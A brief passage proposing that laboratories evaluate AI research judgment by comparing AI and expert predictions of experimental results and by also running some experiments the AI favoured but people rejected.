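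Laboratories could test AI's judgment by asking AI systems and experienced researchers to predict the results of planned experiments. They would also have to run some experiments that AI favored and people rejected. Otherwise, they would learn how well AI judges ideas people already like, but not whether it can find better ones.
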